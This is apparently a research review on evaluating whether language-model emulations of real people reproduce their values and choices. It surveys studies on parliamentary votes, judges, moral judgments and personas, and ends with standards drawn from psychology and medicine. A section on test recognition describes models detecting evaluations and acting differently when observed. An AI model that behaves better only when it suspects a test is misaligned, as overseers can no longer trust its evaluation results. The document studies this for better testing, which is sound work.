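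The best set-up, in which Llama 3.1 70B reasoned before it voted, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. The F1 score for each kind of vote combines the share of predictions of that vote that were right with the share of actual votes of that kind that the model predicted, and the weighted score averages these by how common each kind is. Predicting "for" every time scored 0.666, because about 77% of the votes were in favour. A stronger baseline used a small classifier to judge whether each group's representative had spoken for or against the proposal, and assigned that position to the whole group. It scored 0.762, so simulating each member individually added only about 0.03.

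Party accounts for most of what the personas contributed. With a smaller Llama model, the name alone scored 0.681, the name and national party 0.722, and the full description 0.728. Accuracy was highest for the centrist groups, but the personas added little there. For the liberal group Renew, the simulation scored 0.900, while the baseline of always predicting "for" scored 0.901. The simulation was least accurate for the groups furthest left and right, but it improved on the baseline far more for them. For the far-right Identity and Democracy group, the baseline scored 0.135 and the simulation 0.529.

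Kreutner and colleagues also had a model rewrite each speech to take the opposite side using only the information in the original. Human checkers read one speech per proposal and agreed that 43 of the 47 had reversed. With the reversed debates, the score fell from 0.772 to 0.753 (both without reasoning). Simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups switched to voting against much more often, while the centrists mostly kept their votes. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models have trouble holding views that differ from their defaults. But the defaults also shifted. Without any persona, the same model voted for 43 proposals after the original speeches and 32 after the reversed ones. Nobody knows how the real members would have voted after hearing the reversed speeches, so the experiment measures how stable the simulated members are but not how faithful they are to the real ones.

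A member's votes against her own party would reveal the most about her, because in those votes something mattered more to her than loyalty. When she votes with the party, she may agree with the proposal or may only be loyal, and a model given only her party will predict the vote in either case. Suppose she rebels in five votes out of 100. A model that always predicts the party line is right 95 times. A model that catches three of the rebellions, misses two and predicts two that never happened is right 96 times. Their accuracy is almost the same, even though only the second model has learned anything about her as an individual.

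The study does not score these votes separately. It notes that the models have difficulty when centrist politicians break with their group, and reports that simulated national parties were slightly more united than real ones (a median variance in votes of 0.11 against 0.13). Similar amounts of dissent don't show that the right members dissented. The data could be used for a better test that scores the rebellions on their own, together with the false alarms, and examines the cases where a member's loyalties conflicted because their national party and European group voted differently. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that models may miss such conflicts because a simulated member has no career to lose. Real members can avoid choosing by abstaining, but the best-scoring model almost never predicted abstentions. The Qwen models predicted them more often, but were seldom right when they did.

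### Judges' opinions and judges' votes

A tester can separate a judge's written opinions, which show how she reasons and writes, from her votes, which show what she chose. An emulation can reproduce the reasoning and style of the opinions without reproducing the votes. *JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) describes language models personalised to emulate judicial reasoning in Hebrew, and reports that their output was indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges. The models succeeded at writing like judges, but that doesn't show they would vote like them, because a judge's prose can be equally convincing whichever side wins.

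A language model can sound like a Supreme Court justice without objecting where that justice probably would. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) had models continue real oral arguments by asking the next question as a named justice. When annotators compared pairs of questions for realism, the best simulator won 55.6% of its comparisons (counting a tie as half), and the justices' real remarks won 41.1%, partly because real justices often say something dull about procedure. The researchers then changed the lawyer's last statement to see whether the simulated justice would object. When the lawyer broke the rules of courtroom decorum, even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time. When he provoked the justice with political talking points she was known to oppose, or began arguing for the other side, every simulator objected less than 10% of the time. No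 real justice faced these altered statements, but it is hard to imagine one letting a lawyer change sides without comment.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict Supreme Court justices' votes without seeing their writing style. They used 110 cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent, chosen to give each of 11 justices five opinions of each kind. A language model read a justice's earlier opinions and answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. The answers were averaged into a profile that contained none of the justice's prose. Ten models then received the profile, without the justice's name, and the facts of a new case, and predicted the justice's answer to the main legal question.

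| | Justice wrote for the Court | Justice dissented | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50% |
| With the profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, the models mostly gave the Court's answer, probably because they had memorized the decision. The 50% follows from the design, because each case counts once for each side. With the profile, accuracy on dissents rose by 31.4 points but stayed below chance, while accuracy on opinions for the Court fell by 7.9, so the models had used information about the justice and not merely become less certain.

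To check whether the profile helps only by indicating a justice's politics, Zheng and colleagues removed the question closest to political ideology, and most of the improvement remained (about 10 points overall). The other 13 answers may still indicate politics indirectly, because American judges who favour the literal text also tend to be conservative. Most dissents are also a poor test of individual commitments, because a justice often dissents alongside her usual allies. A case in which a justice's method of interpretation leads her away from those allies is comparable to a vote against one's party, but the study does not score such cases separately.

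### The same verdict for different reasons

Even a correct prediction in a hard case can rest on the wrong reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments he never gave. She either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated her moral character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. Five language models, each playing survey participants of various ages, answered the same questions.

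The models largely reproduced the order in which people ranked the doctor's character. In the first sample, the correlation between the models' and people's average ratings was between 0.90 and 0.95, though it rests on only four averages. The motives were another matter. This is how the ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

| Rating | People | Five models |
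|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor for reporting, but they did not think she was more eager to help others, and they suspected her of more hostility. The models simply rated her as more helpful. In four of the five models, suspected hostility was also less strongly related to the rating of her character than it was among people.

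This difference would matter in a new case, such as one where the doctor reports the fraud because she wants her colleague's job. People who connect hostility with bad character would probably think less of her, while a model that barely connects the two might still give admiring answers about her. Wu and Dreher did not test such a case, and they compared group averages rather than each individual with his or her emulation. Their participants were also explaining someone else's conduct, not their own.

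The scientist's emulation could agree with her about the funder's letter in the same accidental way. She might report the failed experiment because other laboratories would otherwise waste months repeating it, while the emulation reports it because the grant contract requires a full account. To tell these reasons apart, the tester can remove one at a time. In one version, the contract asks only for positive results, but three laboratories are planning the same experiment. In another, the contract requires a full account, but nobody could repeat the experiment because it depended on a telescope that no longer exists. If she wants to save other laboratories time, she will report the failure in the first version and may not bother in the second. An emulation that cares only about the contract will report it in the second version and may not bother in the first.

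Asking the emulation for its reason is quicker, but the answer may not describe what produced the choice. Kreutner and colleagues saw models give plausible arguments, with accurate details of a politician's life, for votes that the politician never cast. A stated reason is more useful as a prediction that the tester can check. If the emulation says it is thinking of the other laboratories, it should choose differently when there are none. The parliamentary study allows a similar check. When given the full description, the smaller Llama model mentioned the member's national party in 51% of its explanations and her age in almost none, and adding the party to the prompt did improve the predictions. The scientist's account of her own reasons needs the same check, because people also misjudge why they act.

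### When the person and the model's training disagree

What a person would do can also conflict with what the developer trained the emulation's underlying model to do. Suppose the scientist, who is scrupulous about data, is also ambitious. When she and a student both have a claim to first authorship of a paper, she takes it herself. Her emulation may give it to the student, because developers train models to be considerate.

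Models seem to start having trouble when a character is selfish in ordinary ways. In the role-playing experiments by Yi and colleagues, most of the drop in fidelity came between flawed but good characters and egoists, not between egoists and villains. Changing the prompt from "you are" the character to "you are playing" the character made little difference. This matters for emulation because nearly all source people sometimes put themselves first, even though most are nothing like villains.

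*Personalized Alignment* found a similar pattern using the value profiles of 152 real people. It measured the rank correlation between each person's values and the values expressed in a model's advice to that person. The correlation averaged 0.13 when Llama 3.1 8B had no information about the person. Training small add-on modules for particular values and naming the relevant values in the prompt raised the average to 0.52. But the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 across groups of people with different top values, and it was lowest for people who put achievement, status or power first.

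Those scores come from a language model, and human readers saw less change. They rated the advice's expression of the targeted values 4.44 out of 6 without personal information and 4.62 when the prompt named those values. They did not rate the add-on modules on this measure. The study also tested advice to a person rather than choices made as that person. Even so, it shows that a judging model can have the same bias as the emulation. When a model graded the logic of the advice, it scored the most strongly personalised answers 0.56 points out of 5 lower than the unpersonalised ones, while human graders scored them only 0.22 lower. A judging model might similarly mark down the ambitious scientist's emulation for bad reasoning when the reasoning was only selfish.

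A model's training need not pull it toward the same preferences in every character it plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much models valued different tasks from their choices between pairs of tasks, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted these values. In Gemma 3 27B, the ordinary assistant and an "evil" persona had slightly opposed preferences (a correlation of −0.15), yet the direction found in the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences (a correlation of 0.24). The model had partly reused its way of representing preferences while changing the preferences themselves. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. They studied simple prompted characters choosing between tasks, so a real person's commitments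 may behave differently. Still, the result suggests measuring the strength of training's pull separately for each emulation and each commitment.

Before running the emulation, a tester can give the underlying model every situation in which the scientist's commitments conflict, with no information about her. The tester then separates the situations where the model's choice matches hers from those where it doesn't, and scores the emulation on each set. If the emulation agrees with her in 95% of the first set and 30% of the second, it mostly does what the underlying model would have done. Pooling the two sets would hide this, especially if she and the model agree on most situations.

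The wording of the request may also affect how strong the pull is. *Judge AI* (2026) asked GPT to decide appeals as a judge, then to predict how 25 American judges would vote on the same material. GPT upheld the lower court more often when deciding for itself than it predicted the judges would. The scientist's tester can make a similar comparison by asking the emulation to answer the student as her and, in a separate run, asking the same model with the same archive to predict what she would do. If the model predicts that she will take first authorship but the emulation gives it to the student, the archive contained enough information about her ambition and the emulation did not act on it, so more letters from her would probably not help.

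## Ruling out memory, the underlying model's values and recognition of the test

An emulation could match the scientist in every situation described so far without having learned her values from her archive. The underlying model might have memorised her public statements, or its own values might happen to agree with hers. The emulation might behave better because it recognises a test. A judge might score its replies too generously because they sound like her.

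### Memory of well-known people

The people enthusiasts propose to emulate, such as Yudkowsky, have often published a great deal, and language models have probably trained on much of it. When an emulation gives such a person's view on a question he has answered in print, it may only be recalling the answer. That may be enough for someone who just wants to know his view, but it gives little reason to expect the emulation to choose as he would in a situation he never wrote about.

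A model can score highly on questions about a public figure when given only the person's name. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures and withheld the most recent fifth of each person's. GPT-4.1 then answered multiple-choice questions about facts from the withheld interviews of 100 people. With only the person's name, it answered 85.9% correctly. Adding 1,000 of the person's earlier answers raised this to 89.3%. The study did not test the model without the name, so some of the 85.9% may come from questions that anyone could guess.

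Removing the name may do little to rule out memory. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the names of fictional characters with a placeholder. GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.884 to 2.792 out of 5, with the largest drop in the score for the character's behaviour (2.839 to 2.607). Llama 3.1 405B's average did not fall. But the prompts kept everyone else's name, so a profile of Harry Potter would still mention Ron and Hermione. The scientist's co-authors and paper titles could identify her in the same way. Misspelling her name wouldn't hide her either, since *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that models reliably match near-miss spellings to the intended person. The models also recognised the least-viewed third of the public figures in its sample about as well as the rest, so a minor celebrity can't stand in for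 a source person the model knows little about.

A private individual is a better choice. The tester can give the underlying model her name without her archive and ask for her views. If the model can't describe them, that is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that her writing was absent from the training data. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that a person's presence in the data is far from enough for a model to recognise the name.

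Another check uses decisions the person made after the model's training data ends. Most of the test questions in *InterviewSim* came from interviews after GPT-4.1's cutoff. Giving the model 100 relevant earlier answers improved its multiple-choice accuracy by 1.7 points both on questions from before the cutoff and on later ones, so memory of the test interviews can't explain the whole improvement. But people may repeat in a new interview what they said in earlier ones. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the model's answers to the person's real answers on a five-point scale. The earlier answers raised this rating by 0.45 points for the quarter of questions most like earlier ones, but by only 0.15 for the most novel quarter. A tester should therefore check that a recent decision was also a new kind of decision for the person.

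A model trained after the scientist published a memoir may improve on one trained before it for reasons other than the memoir. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found that newer models recognised more names in every group it tested, including people who were famous long before any of the training cutoffs. The tester would therefore have to compare the improvement for the scientist with the improvement for people about whom nothing new had appeared.

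An unusually high score can also be a sign of recall. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that a model's simulated population came closer to a well-known official result than people's own reports did, and attributes this to recall. If the scientist's emulation matches her published answers better than the test-retest ceiling allows, it has probably seen them.

For pressure tests, the tester can write new situations and keep them unpublished. The emulation then can't be recalling her answer to that letter, though the plot may still be familiar.

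### Running the tests without the person

To measure what the underlying model contributes, the tester can run the same situations with different information in the prompt. Suppose the model holds back an unrepeated result at these rates:

| Information in the prompt | Result held back |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| "A careful scientist" | 45% |
| Another careful scientist's archive | 50% |
| The scientist's own archive | 90% |

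Another careful scientist's archive produces 20 points of the 60-point gain, so only the remaining 40 depend on having this scientist's archive. The instructions have to stay the same throughout, including the instruction to answer as a person. Otherwise the first row would measure how the assistant answers as itself, and comparisons with it would mix the effect of the instructions with the effect of the archive.

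Peng and colleagues' emulations were barely more accurate than a model with no personal data, which shows why the first two rows matter. The third row matters because any detailed archive might change a model's answers. Gulaya ran this control in *Beyond Recall* (2026) on 14 historical autobiographers, including Saint Augustine and Zitkala-Ša. Software condensed half of each book into a description of how its author reasoned, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used the description to predict the author's responses to situations in the other half. Judging models scored the predictions from 1 to 5. The author's own description raised the average score by 0.35 points over using no description. A randomly chosen author's description raised it by 0.15, and a deliberately mismatched one lowered it by 0.25. Using the right person's description therefore accounted for 0.20 points of the gain, or more than half.

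Some of that gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Refusals made up 93% of the responses with the lowest score. The model hedged in 41.2% of its responses when it had no information about the author, and in 0.4% when it had both the description and a list of facts about the author. The deliberate mismatch has a similar problem, because the model hedged or pointed out the mismatch in 60.6% of those responses. The fall of 0.25 points is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would have followed the wrong person's values. A tester should count refusals separately and choose a substitute whose archive could plausibly be the scientist's.

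The books are in the public domain, so the withheld halves may have been in the model's training data, and a description could have helped the model recall them. The benefit was largest for the authors the model had the least information about, which is some evidence against recall as the main explanation. Gulaya was also testing his own company's product.

When many people have been emulated, a tester can check whether each emulation's answers fit its own person better than they fit anyone else. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses sets of 75 personas and has a judging model match answers to personas. A random guess would be right one time in 75. As with reshuffled predictions, the people should be demographically similar, and in a test of values the judge should see only choices.

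### The assistant beneath the character

The underlying model's values can persist even when it is given a detailed description of somebody else. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict text, a model must learn to represent the many kinds of people and characters who appear in it, which the paper calls personas. Developers then train the model further on conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. According to the persona selection model, this later training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Someone who asks the model to answer as the scientist is asking for a different persona.

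The Assistant might still affect the result in several ways. It might, for example, play the scientist as an actor plays a part, but change the part to suit its own values. This would look the same as a faithful performance unless the scientist's values conflicted with the Assistant's, as they do over first authorship.

The model might also switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by learning to play a well-informed character most of the time and switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 when the subject comes up. The scientist's emulation could similarly answer nine letters as her and the tenth as the Assistant. Its average score would be high even if the tenth letter mattered most.

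Some evidence suggests that an assistant's preferences spread to text the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message which said that a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant solving a harmless dice problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues think several explanations fit this result, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory covers.

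In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the internal activity of three open-weight models, which anyone can inspect. They had each model play 275 roles and calculated its average activity in each role. The roles differed mainly along a scale from figures such as ghosts and bards to professionals such as consultants and reviewers, and the default Assistant was close to the professional extreme. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

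When Lu and colleagues asked for roles near the Assistant's end, such as a researcher or a lawyer, the models usually did the job while still calling themselves AI. When the team pushed the models' internal activity away from that end, the models more often took on another identity, sometimes with a human name and a birthplace. An emulation of a careful scientist might stay near the Assistant, while an emulation of a poet would have to move further away. If the scientist's emulation did stay near, it would be hard to tell whether its good conduct reflected her values or the Assistant's.

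A model's position on the axis also shifts during a conversation. When the models had no assigned role, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis. Practical requests kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the models' own nature moved them away. If emulations behave similarly, a funder's request for a report might bring out the Assistant's honesty while a distressed student's late-night message might not, so the tester should include both kinds of message.

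With an open-weight model, the tester can also push the emulation's activity away from the Assistant and repeat the test with the funder's letter. If the emulation stops reporting the failed experiment, its honesty may have come from the Assistant. But strong pushes made the models' prose mystical or theatrical and eventually degraded it, so the tester would need to check that the emulation could still write a competent report.

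### Recognition of the test

An emulation might report the failed experiment because the model recognises the funder's letter as a test. Suppose it recognises 80% of the pressured letters as tests and reports the failure in 95% of those, but in only 50% of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. If it never mistook real correspondence for a test, the rate there would be 50%. A matched control doesn't solve this, because a letter with a temptation may look more like a test than one without.

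Recognising the test can also make behaviour worse, if the model infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. And better behaviour isn't always more faithful. If an emulation of the ambitious scientist gives the student first authorship because it suspects it is being watched, it has become less like her.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Models released since may well be better.

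*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported evaluation awareness in 2026. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware.

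A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability, by asking models directly, which should reveal more than they would notice unprompted. Other researchers have altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests and found that safety-related behaviour changed, which is evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. That method requires access to the model's internals, and activity that looks like recognition may only be a response to the prompt's format.

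A realistic setting makes the test harder to spot. The tester could put the funder's letter in a mailbox with 50 ordinary messages, earlier correspondence from the same funder and real attachments, and have the emulation deal with all of it. The tester could then ask a separate copy of the model which letters look like tests, and revise those. This assumes that the copy answers honestly. The choice of question matters too, because questions that worked well for one model in *EvalDetectBench* could be close to useless for another.

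Researchers can build a test from a real conversation by deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one, but this doesn't remove every clue that it is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, traces of the model in the original conversation still affected the ratings after the researchers had replaced messages as far as nine from the end. A mailbox of letters invented by another model might contain similar traces. The temptation itself may also reveal the test, since few real letters present such a tidy dilemma.

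The tester can instead compare the test results with what the emulation does in ordinary use. If one message in a hundred puts a commitment under pressure, 1,000 real messages will contain about ten such cases. If the emulation keeps the commitment in nine of them, its true rate of keeping such commitments could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Differences in the senders, the subjects or the sums involved might also make the results differ from the test. Models can also mistake ordinary use for a test. In one part of *EvalDetectBench*, they classified real coding sessions as tests about half the time.

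### Scoring the choice without the style

Judges can score even a perfect set of replies wrongly. People who know the scientist may give high scores for familiar phrasing, and their confidence is a poor sign that they are right. In the human-only rounds of the Personal Imitation Game that Wellyanto and colleagues ran, players who picked the wrong friend were still 71.9% confident on average.

Models used as judges can be biased toward formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. An emulation of someone who writes in bullet points could gain from this bias regardless of the decisions it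 makes.

The best protection is to score an action that can be checked without judging the writing. For example, a program can check whether the file the emulation sent to the funder includes the third experiment. But somebody has to decide whether a vague sentence in an appendix counts as reporting it, and some commitments appear only in prose, such as the scientist's refusal to inflate a reference.

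For those, an editor or a language model can rewrite each answer as a plain statement of what was promised, disclosed and withheld. The scientist's own answers should be rewritten the same way, so that neither set stands out. As with the crossed archives, a second reader should check that the rewriting has not changed any decisions. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* proposes a lighter remedy, in which a separate program identifies a text's stylistic features and gives the judging model instructions for guarding against them, but the judge still sees the original prose.

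Judges should also not know whose answer they are scoring or which version of the test produced it. The judging instructions in *InterviewSim* included the public figure's name. A judging model could therefore use its own memory of the person, which would contaminate the scores even after the tester had removed the effect of memory from the emulation.

Several judges should score each answer independently, because judges can differ widely. In *InterviewSim*, three models checked the same name-only replies for contradictions with known facts and found them in 7.1%, 16.3% and 19.9% of cases. Human readers agreed with the automatic scores mostly when the differences were large. They preferred the higher-scored reply in 93.6% of pairs whose scores were three points apart on the five-point scale, but in only 45.6% of pairs one point apart. People agreed with the judging model more often on contradictions,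 but they had seen its verdict and explanation first, which may have influenced them.

Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly every answer gets the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each mark 90% of replies as keeping the commitment, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. Even a high kappa can't reveal a bias that the judges share, as four of the five models did with formatting. To detect one, the tester can give the judges pairs of answers that express the same decision in different styles and check that the scores match.

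| Threat | Check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Little-known people, unpublished situations and decisions made after the training cutoff | New material may repeat old views or familiar plots |
| Default values | The same tests with no personal data, a generic description and another person's archive | The Assistant may return only in situations nobody tested |
| Recognition of the test | Realistic embedding and comparison with ordinary use | The model may recognise a test silently, and real cases are few |
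| Familiar style | Scored actions, neutral rewriting, hidden identities and several judges | Rewriting may alter a decision, and judges may share a bias |

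## What can count as the right answer

A tester who has ruled out memory, default values and recognition of the test still has to decide what the emulation's choice should match, because "what the scientist would do" can mean several things. A group that set out to build a program to predict patients' wishes about resuscitation describes a similar problem on a BMJ blog. Early on, it had to ask whether the program should predict the instruction a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted.

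Suppose a funder asks the scientist to leave a failed experiment out of her report, and the tester looks for the right answer in four places:

| Standard | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Her past conduct | Six years ago she left one out for another funder |
| Her prediction of her own conduct | She says she would report it |
| The choice she endorses on reflection | After a month's thought, she would report it but warn her student first |
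| Predictions by people who know her | Two of three colleagues say she would report it |

An emulation that reports the experiment without telling the student matches the person's own prediction, but contradicts her past conduct and falls short of her considered choice. The tester should choose the standard before running the test, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever one makes the emulation look good.

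### One act and the average of many

The great advantage of past conduct is that the scientist had something to lose. But the tester has only one old letter, and a person's honesty in one situation is a surprisingly weak predictor of her honesty in a different kind of situation.

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at party games, in athletic contests and at home. A child could, for example, copy from an answer key or keep coins that came with a puzzle. Honesty on one kind of test correlated with honesty on another at only about 0.23 on average. Children were much more consistent within one kind of test. Copying from an answer key correlated at about 0.79 with copying from the key to a similar test months later.

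Walter Mischel, another psychologist, reviewed such findings in 1968 and concluded that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceed about 0.30. The philosopher John Doris built on this work in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that people mostly lack broad traits such as honesty and instead have narrow ones, such as honesty with answer keys, and that small features of a situation often matter more than character. One of his examples is an experiment in which 40 seminary students passed a slumped man on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. If Doris is right, it may be better to test an emulation for the scientist's honesty with funders than for her honesty in general.

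The standard reply, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein made in 1979, is that a single act is a noisy measurement, like a single question on an exam. If different tests of honesty correlate at r on average, the averages of two sets of k comparable tests correlate at

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single tests correlate at r = 0.23, the averages of two sets of nine tests correlate at 0.73, and the averages of two sets of 20 correlate at 0.86. A child's average honesty over many situations is therefore quite stable. Mischel replied that Epstein's data mostly showed people behaving consistently on repeated occasions of the same kind, which nobody had denied. But the arithmetic also applies to different kinds of test.

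Both sides can be right, because averaging over many acts improves predictions of an average much more than predictions of a single act. Even an unlimited record of a child's honesty in other situations would correlate with a single new test at no more than √0.23, or about 0.48. By that measure, the tester could learn from the scientist's whole career how honest she is in general and still have considerable doubt about one funder's letter.

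Mischel later argued that the way a person's behavior varies between situations is partly stable. A child may reliably lash out when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him. In Ahn and colleagues' survey data, too, most of the stable part of people's answers consisted of reactions to particular questions. An emulation can therefore be too consistent, for example if it is fairly honest about everything while the scientist it emulates is scrupulous with funders but careless with expense claims.

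The tester can therefore use past conduct to estimate how the scientist behaves on average across many different situations, or to predict what she will do in a situation very like one she has already faced. Another weakness of records is that people keep them selectively. The scientist's archive will include the letter in which she stood up to a funder, but perhaps not the phone call in which she gave way.

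### What she says she would do

Asking the scientist takes little effort, and the tester can ask about any situation. But people do not always give the same answer twice, and they are least consistent in the hard cases that a test of values needs.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, and in 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

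In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the case, but only 86% to 88% of the time when the case was controversial. Their answers were also less consistent on comparisons they found difficult.

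Some of this instability is noise of the kind that sets the test-retest ceiling, and repeating the question reduces it. If the scientist gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, a tester who asks once gets a different answer 14% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers lowers that error rate to about 5%, and the majority of five lowers it to about 2%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because she may remember what she said. Boerstler and colleagues reordered the patients and their features between sessions to make the repeats harder to notice.

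A person can also be consistently wrong about herself, and repeating the questions won't correct that. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared imagined and real choices between making money and sparing another person from electric shocks. People were more willing to harm someone for profit when the choice was real. In a second study, the more detail people were given about the hypothetical situation, the closer their answers came to what others had done in the real one.

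The gap between what people say they would do and what they do does not always make them look worse. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put participants in front of two cages and told them that five mice would receive a painful shock unless they redirected it to a single mouse. (No mouse received a shock, though participants did not know this.) About 84% redirected it. In a separate group that only imagined the scene, 66% said they would, as ScienceAlert reported. The participants who faced the real cages had also answered standard hypothetical dilemmas. Their answers did not predict what they did with the mice, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision, such as their discomfort.

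The mouse experiment is weaker evidence about self-prediction than it may seem. The standard dilemmas concerned human lives rather than mice, and some participants later said they had seen through the deception. Because different people faced the imagined and real versions, the experiment cannot show how often someone would have been wrong about her own choice. FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to the funder's letter because it pits personal gain against a moral rule. Its result suggests that the scientist, if a tester asks her a one-line question, will give a more principled answer than she would live up to.

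One likely reason is that a calm person misjudges how she will choose when she is frightened, tempted or embarrassed. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a study of trolley problems staged in different settings, calls this the "hot/cold empathy gap" and suggests that people are probably unaware of it. The remedy is to give her the whole situation: the full letter, the budget with the renewal missing, the name of the postdoc who would have to leave. Her answers are still predictions, so the tester should check a few against her real decisions before relying on the rest.

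### What she would endorse on reflection

On seeing the old letter, the scientist might say that she had been wrong to leave the experiment out. Her reflective choice is the one she stands by after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and comparing the case with her principles. Philosophers call the ideal end of this process reflective equilibrium. A reflective choice differs from a prediction of what she would do, because she can sincerely endorse a choice while doubting she would have the nerve to make it.

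People often revise their views when they work through concrete cases. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an experimental agent to make medical decisions for them and saw how it applied their preferences in five scenarios. Nine revised at least one preference. Preferences about lifestyle were stable, while those about the goals of care and about trade-offs with pain and cost changed more. One participant cut two of her ratings from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way of prolonging life. An emulation built from her first answers would have reproduced preferences she gave up during the session.

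However, a changed answer may not be a more considered one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found few signs that reasons had changed people's minds. When 241 of their participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about a scenario had changed their mind, and those people accounted for about 17% of the changes. A tester who takes the scientist's latest answer as her considered one will usually be recording drift. It is safer to count a revision as reflective only if the scientist can give a reason for it, keeps to it a month later, and changes her answer in a version of the case where the reason no longer applies.

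Reflection may also create a view instead of uncovering one. Her conclusion might depend on whether she hears the argument about her student's career before or after the argument about wasted work in other laboratories. The tester can try both orders on different but similar cases. If the two orders lead to different conclusions, she has no single considered choice for the emulation to match.

The emulation could propose choices for the scientist to approve. Medical ethicists have suggested something like this for advance directives, the documents in which people record their wishes in case they later can't decide. A predictor would fill in the form and the person would correct it. But the scientist might approve a draft in her own voice partly because it sounds like her, so she needs the same neutral wording and hidden identities as any other judge.

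Her endorsement can establish how she wants an agent to act for her, but not what she would have done. The old letter suggests that the two may differ.

### People who know her well

Medicine has tested how well close relatives predict a person's choices more thoroughly than any other field, because doctors often need those predictions. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in most American states turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have.

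*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and having discussed the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy.

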